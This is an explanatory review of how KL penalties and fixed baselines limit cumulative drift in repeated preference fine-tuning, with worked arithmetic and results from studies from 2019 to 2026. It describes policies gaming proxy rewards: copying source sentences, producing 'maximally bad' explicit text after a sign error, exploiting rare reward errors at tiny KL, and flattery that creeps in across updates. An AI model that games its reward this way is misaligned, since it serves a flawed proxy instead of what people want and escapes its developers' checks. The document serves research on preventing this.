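# Fixed baselines against gradual drift in preference-based fine-tuning

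## Drift by small steps, and three kinds of fixed baseline

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model will continue a sentence but will not reliably answer a question, so developers train it further. Much of what users recognise as an assistant's manner comes from this later stage, called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists preference tuning as one of three kinds of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

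Developers often repeat preference-based fine-tuning, collecting new judgements on the outputs of each retrained model. If they approve each version by comparing it with the previous one, they can accept a series of small changes that add up to a large change nobody would have approved at the outset. This is cumulative drift. For example, an assistant could become slightly more flattering with each update, but never by enough for developers to reject the update. One remedy is a fixed baseline, a standard of comparison that stays the same while the model changes. It may be a model, a saved version of one, or a written record.

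### From a supervised model to repeated rounds

The standard early recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI turned GPT-3 into its InstructGPT models. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. Written answers are expensive, and Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that comparisons of finished answers are cheaper to collect in quantity. So the developers then have the model write two responses to each prompt and ask an annotator which is better.

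A second network, the reward model, turns these choices into scores. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point higher, annotators should pick it about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero.

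The language model is then trained with reinforcement learning. In this setting it is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the kinds of response that scored well more likely. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

The reward model's score is only a proxy for what people want. Past some point, the policy produces responses that the reward model overrates, and the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To study it without paying annotators, they often use a better reward model in place of people. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, a "gold" reward model labels the training pairs, and much smaller proxy models learn from its labels.

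Repeated rounds address the same weakness. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model was trained on the initial model's outputs, so its scores become unreliable on the higher-scoring outputs the trained policy later produces. Developers therefore gather comparisons on the new outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed this as iterated online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes weekly rounds.

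A training round does not have to start from the previous round's model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a periodic scheme in which the trainers stop every 400 batches, pool all the comparisons gathered so far, and restart both the reward model and the policy from their initial state. Shorter periods give better results but require training more models. The paper's own method avoids this extra training by updating the existing models as data arrive. The need to limit training therefore favours building each version from the last.

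### The penalty and what it does to a model

To hold a policy near its starting point, trainers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short. For a policy π and a reference model π₀ it is an average over responses y that the policy itself writes to a prompt x:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a plain one that the reference model gives 90% of the time and a flattering one that it gives 10% of the time. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a KL of 0.51 nats from the reference. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.37 nats, so KL is not symmetric. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that "KL distance" is only a colloquial term, because KL is not a true metric. Unlike distance on a map, the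 total KL between the start and end of ten small steps can exceed the sum of the KLs for each step.

The reference model is usually the supervised model from which training started, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The trainers then look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty. If one ignores the limits of the network and the optimiser, the problem has an exact solution:

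π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one. If the flattering answer scores one point higher than the plain one and β is 2, its odds rise by a factor of 1.65 and its probability goes from 10% to 15.5%. With β at 0.5, it would reach 45%. The theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* requires the reference to give some probability to every response under consideration, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. This condition excludes very few responses for language models, which give almost any string some tiny probability. A high enough score can therefore make a response likely even if the reference model almost never wrote it.

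*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss still contains the same reference model, so it implicitly imposes the same KL constraint, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes.

A fixed reference limits the total change in the policy. The reference model incurs no KL penalty, and the best policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference does, so β times its KL from the reference cannot exceed its gain in average reward. If rewards span a range of R points, the policy ends at most R/β nats from where it began, regardless of the number of training rounds.

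### Why a baseline that moves does not bound the total

Now let the reference move. At the end of every round the trainers replace the reference model with the current policy (a reference reset) and begin again with the same β. Nothing ties the policy to any version except the last. Suppose also that the reward stays the same and that every round reaches its exact solution. Leaving out the normalising totals, the policies are then

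π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r/β) = π₀ × exp(2r/β)

πₖ ∝ π₀ × exp(k r/β)

The last line is also the solution for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation, but in its experiments the equivalence held only roughly for the proxy reward and failed for the gold reward. In theory, ten rounds at β = 2 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.2. The probability of the flattering answer rises from 10% to 94%, though no single round raises it by more than 13 percentage points.

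Liu and colleagues arrive at the same formula in showing how to imitate a weaker penalty without retraining. They raise the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's to a power λ. A λ of 10 corresponds to a coefficient of β/10, and so to ten chained rounds. They tested several values on Zephyr-7b, a small open chat model, by asking for help making a fake credit card. At λ = 0, which is the unaltered reference model, the response gave the steps. At λ = 1, it advised against the idea and warned of the legal consequences. At λ = 10, it still gave the warning, but words ran together and the text had begun to lose coherence. This is only one prompt, and the method approximates the formula token by token instead of running ten rounds, but a change that clearly improved the model at normal strength was damaging it at ten times that strength.

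Suppose the reward is normally distributed over the initial model's responses, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 2. Each round multiplies the reward distribution by exp(r/2) and renormalises it, which raises the mean by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared difference between their means, so each round's policy is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats from the previous one. After ten rounds the mean reward has risen by 5 standard deviations, and the policy is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats from the initial model, ten times the 1.25 nats found by adding up the KLs of the individual rounds.

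| Rounds | Rise in mean reward (standard deviations) | KL from previous version (nats) | Sum of the steps (nats) | KL from initial model (nats) | Initial model's responses that score at least the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | about 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | about 1 in 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 3.125 | about 1 in 160 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | 12.5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |

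The sum of the per-round KLs grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the KL from the initial model grows with the square of that number. The per-round penalty doesn't reflect this difference, since it subtracts 0.25 points from a gain of 0.5 in every round. By the tenth round, the same coefficient applied to the KL from the initial model would subtract 25 points from a total gain of 5.

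Real training departs from each of the assumptions. Most obviously, trainers refit the reward between rounds. The exponent then contains the sum of all the rewards so far, so the total drift depends on how far those rewards agree. If ten reward models scored ten statistically unrelated qualities, each normally distributed as above, the total would be 1.25 nats, exactly the sum of the steps. The total in the example is ten times larger because all ten rounds push in the same direction. If every reward model scores longer answers higher, that effect accumulates in full, while errors specific to one round add up much more slowly.

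It is hard to say how similar successive rewards are in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of a chat model in production, tested its reward models on batches of comparisons collected after they were trained. The models matched the annotators' choices about 55–60% of the time on static chat data and 50–55% on interactive chats, where guessing would give 50%. These figures suggest that a constant reward describes those rounds poorly, but noisy labels could produce the same results. Low agreement with annotators also does not show that the reward models differ from one another, since they may well share a bias.

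Trainers also stop before a round converges, so each step is shorter than the formula implies. A normal curve has no upper limit, but if the reward has one, responses cluster near it and growth slows, as it does for the flattering answer once it nears 100%. The normal curve is still a fair description over a moderate range. It implies that mean reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL, and Liu and colleagues cite an earlier observation of that pattern in language-model training.

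The most important assumption is that each round refers only to the one before. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, studied a penalty in which a share α refers to the initial model and the rest to the current policy. Their exact solution multiplies the initial model's probabilities, raised to the power α, by the current policy's, raised to the power 1 − α, and by the usual exponential of the reward. If this update is repeated with a constant reward, the exponent converges to r/(αβ). With α at 0.1 and β at 2, the policy in the worked example would approach a shift of 5 standard deviations but not exceed it. Even a small α therefore bounds the total drift, although a bound of 12.5 nats may be too loose to be useful.

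PPO clips how far each update can depart from the current policy. This limit moves with the policy, so clipping alone provides no fixed baseline. According to He and colleagues, clipping is for stability, while the penalty for moving away from the initial model is meant to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward.

There are good reasons to update the reference model during training. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. They write that a reference fixed at the initial policy confines the search to a region around that policy, while an updated reference limits each step but lets the cumulative change carry the model away from it. Models that moved further did better on the kind of problem in the training set. The paper adds that holding a model closer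 to the initial policy is known to reduce forgetting on other tasks. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, developers want much of this change.

The same holds for ordinary assistance, though the evidence is weaker. On a test of helpfulness, He and colleagues found that standard PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons, while a version that split its penalty between the initial and current models beat it in 90.4%. The judge was another language model, so these figures measure that model's preferences. They don't show whether the extra movement away from the initial model included anything a developer would have refused.

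### Three fixed baselines

A penalty for diverging from the initial model restrains training because it is part of the objective and affects every update, even if nobody is monitoring the model. The penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so a change of 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.01 nats to the average. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a shift in tone can be penalised as much as a shift in honesty. Lambert reports that 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no such penalty. He also reports that his own group set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero for a terminal agent after finding that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. He argues that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimisation. Instead of penalising divergence from the initial model, these recipes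 limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples, and that policy changes during training.

Win-rate tests against frozen checkpoints are separate from the training objective. Developers keep an earlier version unchanged, give it and the current policy the same prompts, and ask a human or model judge which response is better. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the current policy wins. Developers have to keep using the same checkpoint across versions, because a test that always compares a policy with its latest predecessor has the same defect as a reference that resets. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early version of this test. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from different points in training, and the Elo scores (the rating system used in chess) calculated from their choices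 did not match what the reward models predicted. Such a comparison can therefore expose an error in the training signal if the judge does not share it. The results may still be hard to interpret, since preferences can be circular and a version that beats its predecessor may lose to an older one.

Periodic review of the whole record covers more than pairs of responses. The record includes the successive versions, samples of their output, the test results, and the reasons people gave for approving each change. Evaluators who took no part in those approvals read it from the beginning and ask whether they would accept the total change if it were proposed all at once. They have not grown used to the previous version and have no earlier decision of their own to defend. However, the review is slow, can cover only a small sample of behaviour, and depends on what other people chose to write down.

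Win-rate tests and reviews only detect drift, which continues unless somebody stops a release, restores an old version or retrains. The KL from the reference can be used either to detect drift or to restrain it. Lambert shows the curves of a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β at zero, in which the trainers logged the KL over about a million episodes but nothing in the objective limited it. A positive β would have made the same quantity a restraint. A restraint acts early but limits good and bad changes alike, whereas people can test for one particular change but find it only after the training that caused it.

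A fixed baseline keeps whatever faults it had when it was fixed, whichever role it plays. The reference model in the credit-card example wrote out the instructions, and a heavy penalty would have kept the trained model close to that behavior. A fair evaluation of a baseline should therefore cover the improvements it prevented and the errors it preserved, as well as the drift it caught and missed. The harm is likely to be greatest where the baseline itself was wrong.

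## Early language models trained with a penalty for leaving the initial model

The penalised objective that developers still use goes back to experiments at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive one. The other two were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers supplied the preferences by picking the best of four outputs for each prompt. The team took the idea of the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used one on models of music and dialogue.

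### A charge on every token

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the penalty on a response splits into one charge per token:

β × sum over tokens of [log π(token | text so far) − log π₀(token | text so far)]

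If the policy has doubled the probability of the token it picks, the penalty is 0.69β. The penalty is negative, and so raises the reward, when the policy picks a token that it has made less likely. In the happy-style task, the KL was about 10 nats over continuations of 24 tokens, so the policy typically gave its chosen tokens about 1.5 times the probability that the initial model gave them. Over 24 tokens, these modest changes multiply to make a typical continuation about 22,000 times as likely as under the initial model.

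Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In the two style tasks they also needed it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only the style. Without the penalty, a policy trained to score well on a classifier of positive product reviews wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, the policy wrote a different kind of gibberish. The penalty kept the text readable by keeping the policy close to a model that already wrote readable text.

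Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks the team therefore let β vary. A controller compared the current KL with a target, 10 nats for happy continuations and 6 for descriptive ones, and adjusted the coefficient:

e = (KL − target) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the policy is at 12 nats and the target is 10, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Doubling β takes about 35 such steps.

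With a constant β, a stronger reward moves the policy further from the initial model. With a target distance, the controller raises β until the policy is back near the target. It also lowers β when the policy is too close. If the target is 10 nats and the policy would settle at 4 under the current β, the controller lowers β until the policy reaches 10. This is useful in experiments whose runs must be comparable, but it is a poor fit for limiting drift because it pushes the policy to the full target distance even when moving further has no worthwhile benefit.

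The method worked well on the style tasks. With 5,000 labelled comparisons, people preferred the trained policy to the initial model 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. It worked less well on summaries, for which the team used a constant β (0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit). With 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news ones. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but had no instructions about copying, and checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

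The penalty did little to stop the copying because the initial model already copied some of the time. It took the first three words of its summary from the start of the article in 10.4% of news summaries, and training raised the figure to 77.6%. A change of that size in one behavior requires a KL of only about 1.25 nats. However, the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 from the trained policy were accurate, compared with 6 from the initial model.

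### The sign error

A programming mistake gave the penalty a harsher test. While reorganising their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, because a policy that maximises the negative of the whole objective gains by leaving the initial model. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and for the penalty the two reversals cancelled out. In effect, training maximised

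−r(x, y) − β × [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

Training therefore pushed the policy toward the continuations that labellers would rate worst, while keeping it close to natural language. The researchers wrote that "the result was not gibberish but maximally bad output". The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

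Simple arithmetic shows how the penalty could allow this. Suppose the initial model writes some class of response once in n attempts. A policy that writes only that class, and keeps the initial model's proportions within it, has a KL of log n nats. If the initial model wrote explicit continuations once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), a policy that switched to them completely would have a KL of 6.9 nats. The happy-style task allowed 10 nats, enough for a complete switch to any class of response that the initial model writes more than once in about 22,000 attempts.

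Staying close to the initial model protected fluency because nearly everything that model wrote was fluent. It could not protect values in the same way, since the initial model could write both acceptable and unacceptable text, and only the reward distinguished between them. Measuring the KL divergence would not have revealed the problem either. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, a safeguard modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker stop the production line.

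### Human preference as optimisation increases

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. They first fine-tuned a model on human-written summaries, then trained a policy with a penalty for diverging from that model. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.05, people preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

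The team also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the scores became useless. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using different values of β, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted and kept falling until the reward model was "anti-correlated with human preferences". One of the over-optimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model.

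Stiennon and colleagues list three policies trained against that same reward model from the same starting point. The policies ended 3.8 nats from that point at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19.0 nats at 0.05. Halving β thus multiplied the KL by five, slightly more than the factor of four that a normally distributed reward would give. The penalty restrained the policy, but a small change in β made a large difference, and the team had to ask people to find out which distances were safe.

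Even the successful policies drifted in ways the penalty did not address. They wrote longer summaries than the supervised models did, and length accounted for about a third of the largest policy's advantage. That policy's KL divergence from its starting point was 14 nats, a total that does not separate the change in length from other changes.

The project also used a fixed baseline to check whether its labellers' standards shifted over months of work, since such a shift could be mistaken for a change in the policy. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones. A change over time in the share preferring one side would have meant that the labellers' standards had shifted. That share stayed roughly constant, within noise.

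### Measuring the fall with a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced such a decline in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

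They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the initial model. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

gold reward = d × (α − β′ log d)

Here α and β′ are constants fitted to the data, and β′ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient β. The curve rises, flattens and falls. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β′ − 1), where the gold reward equals β′d. The gold reward is back at its starting value when d is e times (about 2.7 times) its value at the peak, which means a KL about 7.4 times as large. With α = 1 and β′ = 0.4, numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, the curve looks like this:

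| KL from initial model (nats) | d | Gold reward above initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

Larger proxy models had a smaller β′, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

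The team left the KL penalty out of all these reinforcement-learning runs because of the results of a separate experiment. In that experiment, they trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL coefficient. At any given KL, the policies trained with a penalty had no measurably higher gold reward than those trained without one. A larger coefficient made a policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much like stopping training sooner. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which only widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

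On this evidence, the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the initial model but does not improve the direction it moves in. The limit is still useful over many rounds, because with early stopping somebody has to decide when to stop each time training resumes. Neither the penalty nor early stopping reveals where the gold reward peaks, because the gold reward is not available outside an experiment. In the table, a penalty that holds the policy at 4 nats gives up about a fifth of the available gain, and one that lets it reach 64 nats loses slightly more.

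Gao and colleagues report that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty for leaving the initial model, and they do not know why. However, that limit moves with the policy. Without the explicit penalty, the KL from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as in the ten-round example with a constant reward.

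The experiment also showed that the same KL can correspond to different amounts of optimisation under different methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, and reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same amount of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that, at the same average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A KL threshold that suits one training method may therefore be wrong for another.

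*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's output. Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the 2022 experiments the closest precedent for its own work but notes that they produced no explicit law for this effect.

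A gold reward model also doesn't capture any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The copied summaries of 2019 would have counted as a success under such a model, because the labellers whose choices set the standard preferred them.

### High reward at almost no distance

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be 1 point above the mean on the gold reward. Half the apparent gain is noise, but more optimisation still raises the gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the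 proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how the penalty's effect depends on extreme errors in the reward. They model the reward as true quality plus an error and examine how quickly very high values become rare among the initial model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

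Their first theorem shows that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the initial model, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL, however small, there is a policy that exceeds that reward while staying within that KL. If quality is light-tailed, so that the extreme scores come from error, such a policy may be no better than the initial model. A second theorem shows that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit.

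The proof constructs a new policy that makes very high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the initial model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. The new policy behaves like the initial model, except that it raises the share of responses with rewards above t to 10/t. The last column gives the penalty for the same change when the initial model's reward exceeds t with probability exp(−t), a light tail.

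| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 20 points under the heavy tail and 10 under the light one. At β = 2, the penalty on the heavy-tailed policy in the second row is less than 0.003 points, compared with its gain of about 20. Under the light tail, no policy can gain 10 points without diverging from the initial model by at least about 7.6 nats.

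This failure differs from cumulative drift and is harder to catch with a fixed baseline. For rewards that span a range of R, total divergence is still limited to R/β nats, but that limit doesn't help when the harmful policy is so close to the initial model. In the second row, only one response in 10,000 exploits the reward, and the others are as good as before. Someone who read 300 random responses would have about a 3% chance of seeing an exploit.

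The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about training that caps the KL or steers it towards a target, as the 2019 controller did. They argue that once the reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL limit gains more by giving up quality and exploiting reward errors more severely. They also note that a light-tailed or bounded reward function removes the danger.

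They then measured two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens were too, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely turns up extremes, so they also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced their best string 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.026 points of reward. If the reward were normally distributed, a policy could gain about five standard deviations at that distance.

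These reward models did not show the heavy tails that the theorem requires. However, the test covered only two models, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The assumption that error is independent of quality also seems to fail in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If Gao's proxies had similarly light tails, dependence between error and quality is the more likely reason that gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

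### Changing the reward instead

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that staying near a reference model can be useful, but object that a distance penalty suppresses improvements along with errors and does not determine what training should optimise. A penalised policy is still optimised for the same mistaken reward, though to a lesser extent. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, puts more weight on restraint, writing that the reward is "at best a proxy objective, requiring regularization". Both positions fit the experiments of 2019 to 2022, in which the penalty kept text readable and limited over-optimisation but did not correct the reward's errors.

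Wang and colleagues drop the explicit penalty and instead allow for errors in the reward model. They assume that the true scores for a prompt may differ from the reward model's by a total of up to δ. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the policy's shortfall against the best policy for the true scores. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. Ordinary optimisation without a penalty puts all the probability on the first answer. Their rule puts 70% on the first and 30% on the second, because the second might be better. The KL from the initial model no longer restrains the policy directly, but the algorithm uses it to measure drift when setting δ.

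In experiments, the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, against 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a common variant that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the worst possible reward instead of the worst regret, reached only 0.79. The correction depends on how accurately δ is estimated. If the second answer in the example had scored 0.4, the gap would exceed δ and the rule would put all the probability on the first answer, even if the reward model had ranked the two in the wrong order.

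## Four rounds of feedback training from different starting points

Gao and colleagues trained each policy once, against a fixed reward model. A developer who repeats the process must also choose where each new round starts. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi compared three options over four rounds of training, tracking a gold reward throughout.

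### The experiment

The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, first fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, picked the better one. The team then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters and sometimes with 160 million, on these choices and optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models.

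Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, and one ran with four because computing time was limited. Four rounds took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18 hours.

The first option was to restart every round from the supervised model. The trained policy writes the responses for the next round's comparisons and is then discarded, so only the preference data and any saved reward models carry over. Another was to continue from the policy that the last round produced. The third was to average the network's weights:

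new start = (1 − η) × old start + η × trained policy

η is a number between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 is the same as continuing. The method comes from *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on averaging the weights of trained policies. It is called "linear interpolation towards initialisation", but in Wolf's version the initialisation is the model at the start of the round just finished, which is the supervised model only in the first round. With η at 0.5, each round keeps half of the change it made, and the next round begins from there. Interpolation therefore shortens the steps but doesn't limit their sum.

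### How the distance compounds

For a small change δ in a model's weights, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the standard approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the model's output probabilities. Halving a change in the weights therefore leaves about a quarter of its KL. Over several rounds the KL adds up as in the earlier ten-round example, with the square of the number of rounds if they all push the same way and in simple proportion if their directions are unrelated. Suppose that every round moves the policy 4 nats from wherever it began. The table gives the policy's KL from the supervised model at the start of each round.

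| Start of round | Restarting | Interpolating, η = 0.5, same direction | Continuing, unrelated directions | Continuing, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 36 |

The table only illustrates the pattern, because some of Wolf's policies moved more than 200 nats, where an approximation for small changes may fail badly. The pattern did appear by the fourth round, when the continued and interpolated policies started at a much larger KL from the supervised model, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to compounding.

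### Results from the three starting points

The first round was the same for all three methods, and its gold reward dropped below zero beyond about 200 nats from the supervised model.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust choice. The gold reward improved from round to round and the gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed, with little further gain after the third round. At a given KL, neither of the other starting points gave a higher gold reward than restarting with all the preference data pooled.

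Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with mean gold reward never rising above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy. After long optimisation, a policy puts most of its probability on a narrow set of responses, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to select from.

Interpolation did better, improving on average in each round, but it didn't catch up with restarting. The average doesn't show that the seeds that had over-optimised most strongly stayed bad. A developer usually has one production model rather than eight, and would want to know how likely that model is to be one of the bad ones.

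Even with restarts, some over-optimisation remained after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores after putting both on the same scale. In each round, the mismatch shrank as the policy approached the kind of response the reward model had been trained on, then grew again as the policy moved past it. Retraining extended the range over which the reward model was reliable, but 6,000 steps were enough for the policy to leave it.

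Gao and colleagues had predicted part of this in 2022. They expected repeated rounds to reduce the error from responses unlike the training data, but not the error from selecting high scores, some of which are high by chance. The second kind of error would leave a gap between proxy and gold scores after any number of rounds.

### A penalty too weak to matter

The restarted policies had a fixed starting point and also a fixed reference model, since the KL penalty measured their divergence from the supervised model in every round. For interpolation, the penalty measured divergence from the policy at the start of the current round. Continuing is interpolation with η = 1, so by the same rule its reference model was the previous policy. The comparison therefore changed the starting point and the reference model together.

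The reference can have made little difference, because the KL coefficient β was only 0.0001. A policy 200 nats from its reference lost 0.02 points of reward to the penalty. Even if the reward spanned only one point, the bound R/β would allow a divergence of 10,000 nats. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about resetting the weights but almost none about the KL penalty.

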